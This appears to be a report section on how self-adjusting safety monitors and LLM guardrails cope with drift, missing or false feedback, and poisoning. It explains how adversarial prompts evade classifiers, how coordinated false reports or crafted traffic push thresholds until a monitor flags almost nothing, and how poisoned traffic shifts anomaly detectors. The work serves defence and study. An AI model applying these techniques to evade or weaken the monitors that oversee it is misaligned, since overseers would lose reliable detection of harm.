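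### Comparing scores with a frozen reference

Without correct answers, an alarm has to work from the scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested one on four guardrails and five kinds of shift, with 20 random seeds and two window sizes, for a total of 800 configurations. The alarm compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a stored reference set using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

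$$D=\max_x\left|F_{\text{recent}}(x)-F_{\text{ref}}(x)\right|,$$

where *F*(*x*) is the share of scores at or below *x*. It goes off when *D* exceeds a level that unchanged streams rarely reach.

Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. Leong counted a detection only if the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without a change stayed quiet. By that standard, the alarm succeeded in 86.8% of configurations, with a mean delay of 39.7 items for the smaller window. The alarm eventually went off in all 800 configurations, so the failures were false alarms rather than missed changes. The delay varied widely between guardrails. Detecting paraphrased harmful prompts took 28 items with DeBERTa, a small fine-tuned classifier, and 86 with ShieldGemma.

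This was an easy test, however, because the streams switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. If harm goes from 0.5% to 2.5% of messages, as in the table above, the underlying distributions can differ by at most 0.02 in *D*. In one of Leong's experiments, the alarm levels were 0.19 and 0.29, depending on the reference, so the alarm would almost certainly not go off if harm became five times as common. In a simulation, it detected the change 80% of the time only once about 20% of the traffic had shifted. A detector that accumulates evidence over a longer period detected a 4% shift after about 930 items.

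The alarm also fails when harmful prompts get low scores, which is when an operator most needs it. Leong tested DeBERTa on 22 harmful prompts altered to get past it. DeBERTa scored most of them like ordinary harmless prompts, so an alarm based on its scores missed the change in traffic in 38 of 40 runs.

Leong froze the reference scores before monitoring began and describes this as critical to the validity of the tests. If the reference were last week's traffic, a gradual change would affect both the reference and the current scores, and *D* would measure only one week of that change. With a frozen reference, small changes add up until they are large enough to detect.

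But a frozen reference can also match harmless traffic poorly. When Leong replaced the uniform test prompts with a mixture that included creative writing, code and long conversations, the shift alarm's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on a representative sample brought it down to 2.6%. Leong tested this only with DeBERTa. For long deployments in which harmless traffic drifts, Leong recommends a rolling reference. That would reduce false alarms, but the alarm would again miss the gradual changes that a frozen reference catches. A safer compromise is to replace the reference occasionally with a new sample that people have checked for harm.

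Leong also tried to correct the guardrails after an alarm without collecting new labels. For each prompt, the method produces a set of plausible verdicts that should include the right one 90% of the time. After an alarm, it gives more weight to old calibration examples that resemble the new traffic. A small classifier estimates the weights by learning to tell old prompts from new ones, and the method limits each weight to between 0.1 and 10.

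Reweighting did almost nothing for three of the four guardrails. The small classifier had hundreds or thousands of numbers describing each prompt but only a few hundred prompts, so it separated old from new perfectly and gave every calibration example the same minimum weight, which is equivalent to no reweighting. The share of Llama Guard's sets that contained the right verdict had fallen from 89% to 17.5% on paraphrased prompts, and the correction raised it to 19%.

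The failure produced no error message, and a standard diagnostic looked healthy. Effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, is low when a few examples dominate the calculation. With 300 equal weights it is 300, the best possible value. Describing each prompt with only 32 numbers made the method work again on real jailbreak prompts, which people write to get round a model's safeguards. The share of sets with the right verdict rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not repeat this on the other shifts. The method assumes that only the mix of inputs changes, but in this test the old examples were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so these figures are a poor guide to how well it works when its assumptions hold.

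### Looking for misses

A classifier's confidence is not a reliable warning of misses. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulated updates to the model underneath a safety classifier and found that high-confidence verdicts were right only 36% of the time at the largest drift tested. To know about misses, an operator has to measure or estimate them directly.

*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared a broad measure of drift with narrower ones, using a toxicity classifier trained on older comments from the Civil Comments dataset and applied to later ones. The broad measure, based on short letter sequences, was 0.0775, far below its trigger of 0.30. The share of comments that the classifier called toxic hardly changed. Yet the share of comments that were toxic but missed rose by 1.23 percentage points, above its trigger of 0.5, and attacks on identity groups also increased.

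The broad measure was unlikely to trigger an alarm, because even a switch to a different dataset, DynaHate, raised it only to 0.2796. Xin and colleagues computed the misses from true labels, which a live service doesn't have. They suggest delayed reviews or disagreement between models as substitutes, but did not test either. The measure would also rise if toxic comments became more common, so it cannot by itself show that the form of harm has changed.

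After the alarm, Xin and colleagues retrained a small part of the classifier on 800 recent labelled examples, chosen mainly from likely misses, likely false alarms and uncertain cases. On Civil Comments, sensitivity rose from 84.5% to 87.8%, while specificity appears from the reported figures to have stayed at about 79%. Retraining on 800 randomly chosen examples, balanced between toxic and harmless, gave a sensitivity of only 85.0%.

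On DynaHate, sensitivity increased much more, from 71.1% to 85.2%, compared with 81.7% for random examples. But the figures imply that specificity fell from about 37% to 29%, so the updated classifier flagged roughly seven in ten harmless comments. Some of the gain may have come from the threshold alone. Xin and colleagues chose the updated classifier's threshold on new data, aiming for 85% sensitivity, while the original classifier kept a threshold chosen on old data. They did not test the original classifier with a new threshold.

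Operators can also estimate misses without labelling live traffic. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) attach probes to a guardrail's internal state and train them on labelled examples to estimate the probability that each verdict is wrong. They use separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, because a wrong "safe" verdict is a miss and a wrong "unsafe" verdict is a false alarm. If the average estimate for passed items is 2%, about 2% of them are harmful, as long as the estimates remain accurate.

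The probes can also reverse verdicts that are probably wrong. With Llama Guard on one dataset, these reversals caught 35% of the harmful items the guardrail had missed and reduced false alarms from 4.1% to 2.6% of harmless items. Probes that use only the guardrail's final score caught fewer misses in every comparison, so the internal state evidently holds information about harm that no threshold on the score could recover. Operators need access to that internal state, so they can't use this method with guardrails they reach only through an outside provider's interface.

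To test detection, Sandoval and Topcu added items from a harm category that the probes had not been trained on, gradually raising their share of traffic from zero to 30%. The alarm went off in all 100 runs across ten categories, at a median share of 11.5%. By then about 420 items from the new category had arrived, and the guardrail would have wrongly passed between 45 and 170 of them, depending on the category. The alarm also went off in 14 of 90 runs with no new harm. A comparison of scores like Leong's also detected the new harm in all 100 runs, slightly later at 13.4%, and raised no false alarms in the clean runs. The probes' advantage is therefore mainly in correcting verdicts, and much less in detecting change.

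After an alarm, people labelled new items and Sandoval and Topcu refitted the probes. In 79 of 100 cases, the updated system came within five percentage points of its earlier standard for both misses and false alarms, usually with 600 or fewer labels. This test is lenient, and the update increased sensitivity on held-out data in only 44 of those 79 cases.

Sandoval and Topcu also ran five sequences in which one new category followed another. After each successful repair, they updated the alarm's reference to include the harmful traffic that had set it off. Two sequences ended with a category that triggered no alarm, and in the longest one, more than half of the reference had by then come from earlier attacks. Items are labelled only after an alarm, so none were labelled in those last campaigns, and it is unknown how much harm got through. Keeping the original reference alongside the updated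 one would guard against such missed attacks, but would cause more false alarms as harmless traffic changes.

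## Missing, false and reordered feedback

Because reviewers mainly see flagged or reported items, most misses go uncounted, and the gap can be large.

*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) measured the gap on the social network Bluesky. Human annotators found 27 harmful posts in a random sample, and Bluesky's moderation service had labelled six of them, a sensitivity of 22%. With so few harmful posts, the true figure could be from about 11% to 41%. Every labelled post in the sample was harmful, so a reviewer who checked only labelled posts would have found no mistakes. All six labels were automatic, since moderators usually review only posts that someone has reported or a system has surfaced.

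User reports don't make up for missing feedback. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest makes daily estimates of the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Across policies, this share correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, partly because some people don't report harmful content they were looking for.

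Appeals reveal only false alarms, because nobody appeals when a harmful message gets through. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) argues that appeals are too selective to estimate a platform's total errors, but that they can set a lower bound. If 60 senders win their appeals, the monitor raised at least 60 false alarms, even if those senders are not typical. An update rule that treats successful appeals as a full count of false alarms will undercount them. If one false alarm in four leads to a successful appeal, a rule that holds successful appeals at 1% of harmless traffic will settle at a real false alarm rate of 4%.

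### Reviewing a random sample of unflagged items

The standard remedy is to check a random sample of unflagged items, as Vishwakarma and colleagues also did, and scale up the misses found, so that each miss in a 1% sample counts as 100. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a production system for screening content quality and estimates the system's miss rate this way.

The estimate is unbiased, but it can be useless when harm is rare. At a threshold of 0.8, the example monitor catches 40 harmful messages and misses ten among the 9,761 it passes, so its true miss rate is 20%. A 1% sample of the passed messages contains about 98, and nine times in ten it will include no misses, giving an estimated miss rate of 0%. If it includes one, the operator will estimate 100 misses against 40 catches, a miss rate of 71%. *PinSieve* caps extreme weights, which reduces these swings but makes the estimate too low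 on average.

Dobi and colleagues give a formula for the number of reviews needed. If a share θ of the items is harmful and the operator wants to know that share to within *h*, with 95% confidence, the number is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{1.96^2\,\theta}{h^2}.$$

In the example, about 0.1% of unflagged messages are harmful. Measuring that rate to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 15,400 reviews, or 128 hours of work at 30 seconds each. Reviewers would find about 15 misses, and the operator could conclude only that sensitivity is between about 73% and 89%. Measuring the rate to within 0.01 percentage points would take 384,000 reviews. The number of reviews needed hardly depends on the volume of traffic, so such checks are much easier for a large platform than for a small one.

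Pinterest cuts the cost by sampling items more often if many people have seen them or an existing model rates them as risky. It then weights each sampled item to cancel out this preference. Every item has some chance of selection whatever its risk score, so the estimates remain comparable when the platform changes its enforcement thresholds. That makes the method well suited to checking a self-adjusting monitor. The margin of error grows when the model rates a form of harm as safe, because such items rarely enter the sample and carry very large weights when they do, but the estimate is still right on average.

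Pinterest also has a language model label the sample, which is about 15 times as fast as human review and costs less than a tenth as much. But when harm is rare, a labeller's false positives can outnumber the harmful items. If 0.1% of items are harmful and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of the harmless ones, about half of the items it marks as harmful are harmless. A rule that used these labels to control misses would make the monitor much too strict. Dobi and colleagues can correct the estimate if they know the labeller's error rates, but measuring a false positive rate of 0.1% takes as many checked items as measuring a harm rate of 0.1%.

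### What theory can promise with partial feedback

Some recent theory deals directly with errors that are visible only after a review. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, study a system in which an AI judge scores how safe each item seems. A human reviews every item below a threshold and a random share γ of those above it. A harmful item that turns up in a random check makes the system considerably stricter, and one that was already due for review makes it slightly more lenient. The aim is to let at most a share α of harmful items escape review. With step size η, the share that escapes differs from α by no more than

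$$\frac{1/\eta+1/\gamma}{n},$$

where *n* is the expected number of harmful items so far. The result needs no assumption about the traffic, and unlike the guarantees on false alarms it limits misses.

However, *n* counts only harmful items. With η = 0.01 and random checks on 1% of passed items, reaching a margin of five percentage points takes 4,000 harmful items, or 800,000 messages at the example's rate. Rare checks also cause very large steps, as with the simpler update rule. Reducing η to 0.0001 to prevent this raises the requirement to about 40 million messages.

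Gibbs and colleagues offer another version for rare errors, which limits unreviewed harmful messages as a share of all traffic. Its guarantee takes effect much sooner but can provide little protection. If 0.5% of messages are harmful, a monitor that misses all of them still meets a limit of 1%.

They also prove that incomplete feedback slows learning. For a method that tries to meet its error target with as little reviewing as possible, the worst-case shortfall after *T* items shrinks no faster than $T^{-1/3}$, even if traffic is stable. Halving the shortfall therefore takes at least eight times as much traffic, whereas it would take four times as much at the usual statistical rate of $T^{-1/2}$.

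In tests on two sets of language model responses, the methods kept the share of unsafe responses that escaped review close to the target on one set. On the other set, which included prompts disguised to fool automated judges, two of the three methods slightly exceeded the target. Unsafe responses made up 30% and 21% of the two sets, at least 40 times the share in the message example. The theory also assumes that human reviewers are always right.

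Yang, Kim and Park (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, study a milder form of missing feedback. Their system returns a set of possible answers and always learns whether the set contained the correct one, but it sees the correct answer only when the set contained it. They prove a long-run limit on misses for arbitrary data, though in their tests the answer sets were larger than with full feedback. A guardrail usually has less feedback than this, because it receives no signal when a miss occurs.

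### How false reports move the threshold

False reports of false alarms can raise the threshold to 1, where the monitor flags nothing. Take the rule with a 1% false alarm target and a step of 0.01, and suppose that reported false alarms stay at 2% of traffic whatever the threshold. In every 100 items, the two reports raise the threshold by a total of 0.0198 and the other 98 items lower it by 0.0098, for a net rise of 0.01. The threshold therefore climbs from 0.80 to 0.90 in 1,000 items and reaches 1 after another 1,000.

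With honest reports, the threshold would have settled near 0.87. The rise is justified at first, because at 0.80 the monitor flags 2% of harmless messages. By the time the threshold reaches 0.90, the monitor flags only 0.5% of them, and three-quarters of the reports are false. Over the whole rise to 0.90, only seven or eight of the 20 reports have to be false.

An operator can limit the damage by accepting a report only if it matches an alarm in the log. At a threshold of 0.90, the example monitor flags 0.8% of all messages, so a false alarm rate of 2% is impossible. Even if senders disputed every alarm, the threshold would stop near 0.89, where the monitor flags 1% of all messages. This check is weaker against people who can also send messages that trigger alarms.

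Wang and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on corrupted feedback, derive a general bound. Let $G_+$ be the number of invented false alarms, which someone reports although they didn't happen, and $G_-$ the number of real false alarms that go down as correct decisions. With scores between 0 and *B*, the average false alarm rate differs from the target α by at most

$$\frac{B+\eta}{\eta T}+\frac{|G_+-G_-|}{T}+\frac{\max\{(1-\alpha)G_+,\;\alpha G_-\}}{T}.$$

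The first term is the margin that already applies with honest feedback. The second is the imbalance between the two kinds of false report. An invented false alarm leaves the threshold one step η higher than a true report would, and a concealed one leaves it one step lower, so equal numbers cancel out. The third term allows for the threshold moving past the ends of the score range. Honest feedback would move it back at once, but false reports can keep moving it further out.

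For 10,000 items, a 1% target and a step of 0.01, the terms in percentage points are:

| False reports | Honest margin | Imbalance | Overrun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 0 | 0 | 1.01 |
| 50 invented, 50 concealed | 1.01 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.51 |
| 100 concealed | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 2.02 |
| 100 invented | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 3.00 |

A hundred invented reports are more serious than a total of three percentage points suggests. They fill the entire quota of 100 false alarms, so the rule drives real false alarms towards zero, which it can do only by flagging almost nothing. This increases misses, which the bound doesn't count.

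Even random reporting errors can produce far more mistakes of one kind than the other. With a 1% false alarm target, correct decisions outnumber false alarms by 99 to 1. If every report has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 99 correct decisions will be reported as false alarms for each false alarm reported as correct. Those 99 are enough to reach the 1% target on their own. Checking reports against the alarm log removes most of this imbalance. By a rough calculation for this example, the real false alarm rate would then rise only from 1% to about 1.2%, even if reviewers got a random fifth of their verdicts on alarms wrong.

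### Two repairs for false reports

Wang and colleagues' first repair is a filter. When the threshold is outside the range of possible scores, the threshold alone determines whether a harmless item triggered an alarm, so the filter discards any report that contradicts it. This removes the third term of the bound. In the example, the threshold would still climb to 1, but it would stay near there instead of rising to 2 or 3, and the monitor would recover sooner once the false reports stopped.

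The second repair also estimates how often reports are false. In occasional test rounds, the system sets its threshold to one end of the range, where the truthful report is known in advance, and compares that with the report it gets. It then uses the estimate to correct later reports.

The researchers tested both repairs on 10,000 images from 100 classes, with randomly flipped reports and a target miss rate of 10%. Without a repair, the system's answer sets grew until they contained nearly all 100 classes. The filter made them smaller, but still larger than necessary. The second repair used the first 50 images as test rounds and afterwards kept the miss rate close to the target at every level of corruption. It almost matched a version that knew the true share of flipped reports.

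These results are less reassuring for a safety monitor. In the image test, a threshold that was too high made the answer sets too large, which is a cautious error, but in a monitor that counts false alarms it lets harm through. Test rounds are also risky for such a monitor, because with a 1% target it would have to pass everything in 99% of them.

To handle deliberately corrupted feedback, Wang and colleagues put a test round at the start of each block of items. They assume that reports stay equally true or false for most of the block. The method stayed close to its target when test rounds were frequent enough. But if an attacker tells the truth in the test round and lies for the rest of the block, the assumption fails and the bound is no longer useful.

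### False reports in practice

Gmail has long dealt with both missing and false reports. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, 2007) explained that Gmail counted each sender's spam and legitimate mail, based partly on users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". Mail from senders with very low reputations went straight to spam, and a reputation could change very quickly.

Users labelled only the filter's mistakes, and many never labelled any. If fewer than half of the recipients reported a new kind of spam, most of it could enter the training data as good mail. False alarms were even harder to learn about because many people rarely checked their spam folder. Taylor and colleagues used several heuristics to choose training examples but did not describe them.

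Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to throw Gmail's filter off. Gmail faced at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not report how far these attempts moved the filter, so the post is evidence that attackers try this, but not that it works.

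Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research team, recommends three defences but does not say which of them Gmail used against these campaigns. He advises operators to limit how much of the training data can come from any small group of users or internet addresses. They should also compare a new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic before release, and require it to pass a test on a curated set of attacks and normal content. The last two defences work because they use a fixed reference, meaning data or a model version that new reports cannot alter.

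Coordinated reports can also target harmless content. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in the Google and Apple app stores to lower its ranking. Bursztein does not say what the app stores did about these ratings, but also describes a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor. If a platform's monitor learned from user complaints, such a campaign would make the monitor stricter towards the campaign's target. Bursztein advises platforms never to let feedback lead directly to a penalty, and to first check that it is authentic and combine it with other signals.

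### Random errors and coordinated ones

*LiSA*, the research system that turns user reports into rules around a fixed guardrail, checks how much evidence supports a rule before using it. For each general rule, it counts the reports that agree with it, *s*, and those that contradict it, *c*. It then calculates a cautious estimate of the rule's reliability, which the true reliability exceeds with 95% probability (the 5% quantile of a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*) distribution). *LiSA* gives the rule to the guardrail only if this estimate is at least 0.55. That takes five agreeing reports with no contradictions, or about seven with one.

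The researchers simulated five to ten days of use on three datasets and flipped a random share of the reported labels. They measured performance with macro-F1, which averages how well the guardrail handles cases it should allow and cases it should refuse. A perfect score is 1.

| System | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail without adaptation | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
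| General rules without an evidence check (ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| *LiSA* | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

The evidence check accounts for much of this robustness. With 20% of labels flipped, *LiSA* scored 0.854 without the check. It scored 0.883 when it used the plain share of reports that agreed, which treats one agreeing report out of one the same as 20 out of 20.

Random flips, however, are a poor model of coordinated false reports. If each report has an independent 20% chance of being false, five in a row will all be false about once in 3,125 times, whereas five people who agree on a false report can produce that result every time if nobody contradicts them. The check counts reports as if they were independent, and the researchers acknowledge that real reports may be correlated or systematically wrong.

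Two details of the design make coordination easier. All of a day's reports in favor of the same verdict count as initial support for a new general rule, even if they concern different kinds of cases. *LiSA* also creates narrower rules wherever similar cases have received opposite labels, and these rules skip the evidence check. One false report and one genuine report can create such a rule, although the guardrail also receives the number of reports that support it. The simulation also favored the system by reporting every mistake it made, including every miss.

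Weighing evidence therefore protects well against careless users, but *LiSA*'s tests provide little evidence on whether it protects against organised ones. Limiting how much any one group can contribute, as Bursztein suggests, addresses coordination more directly, but the operator must recognise which accounts belong together.

### True reports, chosen or reordered

Feedback can mislead a monitor even if every report is true. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) simulates an organiser who assigns reviewers to items and knows their past judgements. In one test, 104 people each judged the safety of three AI responses. The organiser could not change anyone's workload, the number of judges per response or the balance of men and women. When the organiser chose reviewers likely to call each response unsafe, the trained model flagged 72.4% of new responses, up from 15.6%.

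The effect varied widely. On another split of the same data, the share rose only from 0% to 5.0%, and on one larger dataset the increase could have been due to chance. Steering also made the model more lenient in a test with ratings of hazards in road videos. It cut the share of videos the model flagged by 9.5 percentage points, and the model missed more of the serious hazards. When Liu and colleagues assigned some reviewers by a rule that ignored past judgments, the organiser had less influence.

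The order in which true reports arrive can matter as well. *ConformalShift* (Vashagh and Vashagh, 2026) studied a heart monitor in which a fixed classifier assigns each heartbeat to a type. A second layer lists every plausible type, using a separate self-adjusting threshold for each. When the classifier mistakes a ventricular beat, a kind of abnormal heartbeat, for another type, this layer often still lists the ventricular type. Here a higher threshold makes the monitor more sensitive. Verified diagnoses arrive a few beats late, and recent ones count slightly more than old ones.

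The simulated attacker could change only the order of the 16 or 24 events before a chosen beat, moving each by at most four or eight places. The heart signals, diagnoses and classifier scores stayed the same. Reordering changed which diagnoses had reached the monitor by the time it judged the chosen beat. In one case, this lowered the ventricular threshold from 0.959 to 0.880. The beat's score of 0.906 was above the new threshold, so the monitor no longer listed the beat as possibly ventricular.

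| Data and classifier | Suppressed by chosen order | Suppressed by random orders |
|---|---|---|
| Main dataset, Extra Trees | 4 of 6 (67%) | 4.4% |
| Main dataset, HistGradientBoosting | 6 of 10 (60%) | 12.0% |
| Second dataset, Extra Trees | 5 of 15 (33%) | 5.0% |
| Second dataset, HistGradientBoosting | 5 of 15 (33%) | 4.5% |

The samples are very small. The 95% confidence interval is 30% to 90% for the four out of six, and 31% to 83% for the six out of ten. All the targets were beats the classifier had got wrong and the second layer had rescued, so the rates don't apply to ventricular beats in general. The attacker also knew everything about the monitor. Still, the gap between chosen and random orders is large in all four comparisons. The results for random orders also suggest that ordinary network delays could occasionally suppress a rescued beat without any attacker.

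The monitor's large step size probably contributed a good deal. The step was 0.08, 16 times the one Gibbs and Candès used in their forecasts, and a single diagnosis can cause a drop about as large as the one from 0.959 to 0.880.

Vashagh and Vashagh suggest authenticating timestamps, rejecting stale feedback and limiting large threshold changes, but they tested only a tighter limit on reordering. When the attacker could move events by four places instead of eight, successful attacks with the Extra Trees classifier fell from four of six to one of six on the main dataset, but only from five of 15 to four of 15 on the second.

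The monitor can also update its threshold in batches. Gibbs and colleagues describe a version of their method that keeps the threshold fixed for a whole batch and then applies the sum of the corrections, so the order of reports within a batch has no effect. An attacker could still gain by moving a report from one batch to the next. Larger batches reduce the number of boundaries between batches, but they also widen the guaranteed margin, because the term 1/γ in the bound is multiplied by the size of the largest batch.

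## How far poisoned traffic can move a monitor that learns from it

A monitor that learns what normal traffic looks like needs no feedback, because it learns from the traffic itself. Anyone who can send it traffic can therefore influence what it learns, and an attacker can try to make a harmful item look normal.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) calculates how far poisoned traffic can move a very simple detector. The detector represents each item as a point in space, using numerical features as coordinates. It flags any new item that lies farther than a threshold distance *r* from the average of the items it has accepted. Only accepted items update the average. Several intrusion detection systems have worked this way.

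The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular item that lies outside the radius, *r*. They can send new items but cannot alter stored ones. The detector learns only from items it accepts, so a useful hostile item can lie at most *r* from the current average. Kloft and Laskov measure the attacker's progress by how far, in radii, the average has moved towards the target.

### How memory affects the shift

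Suppose the detector starts with *n* clean items and everything after that is hostile. If it never discards data, the *k*-th hostile item is one of *n* + *k* items in the average and can move it by at most 1/(*n* + *k*) radii. After *i* hostile items, the total shift *D* is therefore limited to

$$D\le\sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{1}{n+k}\le\ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right).$$

A detector that has to follow changing traffic must let old data go. In the version that Kloft and Laskov analyse most fully, each new item replaces 1/*n* of the average, so *n* acts as the length of a window. Every hostile item then has the same influence however many came before it, and the shift can reach

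$$D=\frac{i}{n}.$$

For *n* = 1,000, the attacker needs roughly these numbers of items:

| Shift in radii | Unlimited memory | Window of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

When a detector never drops old items, an attacker needs far more poisoned items to shift its average a long way, but the detector also barely adapts to changes in normal traffic. If normal traffic changed after 100,000 items, the next 1,000 would move the average only about 1% of the way to its new level. With a window that dropped the oldest items, the average would by then have moved all the way, as long as the detector accepted the new traffic.

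Changing which old data the detector drops does not solve this. Dropping the oldest item or a random one is no safer. Kloft and Laskov also simulated a detector that drops the stored item most similar to the new one, which should preserve variety. The attacker still made steady progress, and when each item had many features, this detector was even easier to move than the one that replaces part of its average.

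Some detectors keep a store of old examples, called a replay buffer, and reuse it at every update so that they still recognize earlier threats. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that a single corrupted example in this store can affect every later update. If a detector learns from a moving window of recent traffic instead, newer honest traffic eventually replaces the corrupted example.

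### What honest traffic does to the limit

An attacker rarely supplies all the traffic. If a share ν of the items is hostile, each hostile item pushes the average outwards by up to 1/*n* radii. Honest items lie, on average, where the detector started, so each one pulls it back by *D*/*n*. The shift stops growing when the two effects balance:

$$\nu\cdot\frac{1}{n}=(1-\nu)\cdot\frac{D}{n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad D=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

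| Attacker's share of traffic | Largest expected shift in radii |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 |
| 5% | 0.053 |
| 10% | 0.111 |
| 20% | 0.250 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |

This is much more reassuring than the logarithmic bound, because a longer attack cannot push the average past a fixed limit. To move the average by three radii, an attacker must control three-quarters of all traffic, however long the attack lasts. The window length cancels out of the limit and affects only how fast the average approaches it. If the attacker controls 5% of traffic and the window is 1,000 items, the expected shift reaches 94% of the limit after 3,000 items.

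The actual shift varies around its expected value, with a standard deviation that could be as high as 0.024 radii in this example, so the average can sometimes drift well past 0.053. Longer windows reduce this variation.

Whether 0.053 radii is a small shift depends on how far outside the boundary the harmful items lie. In a 2010 preprint of the paper, Kloft and Laskov measured this distance using real web requests and 20 kinds of attack on web servers. They set the radius to give a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii beyond it, so an attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. They tested this prediction on an attack that should need 15.2%, and it succeeded with 16% of the traffic but failed with 14%.

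Unlimited memory offers almost no protection at such short distances. It raises the number of hostile items needed for a shift of 0.18 radii from 180 to 197, as the table of item counts shows. A cap on the attacker's share of traffic is more useful. Kloft and Laskov argue that supplying 5% or more of the traffic to a busy site would be very expensive, but doing so on a small site would be much cheaper. For the example monitor, 5.5% of its 10,000 messages is 550.

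### Halting when false alarms rise

The formula ν/(1 − ν) assumes that the detector accepts every honest item, however far the average has moved. Kloft and Laskov themselves call this assumption artificial. In reality, once the average had moved far enough, the detector would start to flag some honest items. Those items would no longer pull the average back, so the attacker could then move it faster.

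To prevent this, Kloft and Laskov add a safeguard. If the false alarm rate exceeds a limit α, the system stops learning for a time and reloads a state known to be safe. The expected shift then stays below

$$\frac{\nu/(1-\nu)+\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

When 5% of the traffic is hostile, the limit rises from 0.053 radii to 0.058 if α is 0.5%, and to 0.074 if α is 2%. In the web traffic tests, an α of 0.5% was high enough to keep small disturbances from repeatedly triggering the safeguard.

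The system needs an estimate of its false alarm rate before it learns from new data. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding the data back, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the rate. With 10,000 harmless messages a day, a rate of 0.5% means about 50 false alarms, which would give an estimated range of roughly 0.36% to 0.64%. Someone would still have to confirm that those alarms were false.

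If a monitor combined this safeguard with a self-adjusting threshold, the safeguard might never trigger, because the threshold would rise and bring false alarms back to their target first.

Halting can also stop the system from learning just when it needs to adapt, because a change in harmless traffic can raise false alarms too. An attacker could cause false alarms on purpose to keep learning switched off. Kloft and Laskov do not consider that kind of attack, but it would freeze the monitor, which is usually a milder failure than poisoning it.

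### How well the assumptions fit a public guardrail

Some of the assumptions favor the attacker. Kloft and Laskov suppose that the attacker always knows the detector's exact state and can create an item at the best possible point. An attacker has less freedom with real items. In tests against the detector that drops similar items, hostile web requests moved the average only about half as fast as the simple i/*n* formula predicts.

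Other assumptions are generous to the operator, and a guardrail open to the public could easily break them:

| Assumption | Public guardrail |
|---|---|
| The starting data are clean | Plausible if people have checked them |
| Honest traffic keeps the same average | Unlikely, since drift is the reason for learning |
| Hostile items are a limited share of traffic | Uncertain if accounts are cheap |
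| Hostile items are evenly mixed with honest ones | Unlikely |
| The radius never changes | False if the threshold adjusts itself |

Hostile items move the average much further when they arrive together. With a window of 1,000, a run of 180 hostile items can move the average by 0.18 radii, enough for any of the 20 web attacks. Those items are only 1.8% of a day's 10,000 messages, and if they were spread evenly through the day, they would move the average by about 0.018 radii. A cap on any group's share therefore has to apply within each learning window, not just over the day. Separate models for each language or customer make the problem worse, because the same number of hostile items is a larger share of a smaller stream.

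Kloft and Laskov's most important assumption for this report is that the radius is fixed, so their limits do not cover a monitor that adjusts its own threshold. They note that operators usually set the radius by hand after looking at alarms, and that letting it update would expose it to poisoning as well.

Such a threshold can be much easier to move. A rule with a 1% false alarm target in effect moves the threshold to the score that 99% of harmless items stay below. Suppose an attacker sends harmless messages that score close to 1 and make up 0.5% of harmless traffic. Each one causes a genuine false alarm, so no one has to send a false report. Ordinary users' messages can then cause only half of the false alarms that the target allows. In the example, the threshold settles at 0.90 instead of 0.87, and the monitor catches 30 of the 50 harmful messages instead of 33. Once the attacker's messages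 make up more than 1% of harmless traffic, they exceed the target by themselves, so the threshold rises past their scores and the monitor flags almost nothing.

### Gradual poisoning of a network detector

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) tested poisoning on a detector with a more complicated model in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*. They used traffic from Abilene, a research network with 12 main connection points. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main patterns in which traffic on different links rises and falls together, and it flags volumes that these patterns don't explain.

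The simulated attacker controlled one connection point and planned to send a flood of traffic along one route. During the training week before the flood, the attacker added traffic to that route and made its volume more variable. PCA finds the directions in which data vary most, so the detector came to classify large swings on the route as normal.

Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of floods. When the attacker added an average of 4% to the traffic on the affected links, the miss rate doubled, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. Slower poisoning with smaller additions was more effective. After three weeks in which the volume grew by 5% a week, the detector missed half of the floods. The detector retrained each week on traffic that it had accepted, so each round of poison made the next one look less unusual.

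These figures describe an attacker who sees only one entry point. In *ANTIDOTE*, a later paper, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) also simulated an attacker who knew all present and future traffic and could add to any link. With the same 10% increase, the miss rate reached 38%. The researchers consider that much knowledge unrealistic and used it to explore the worst case.

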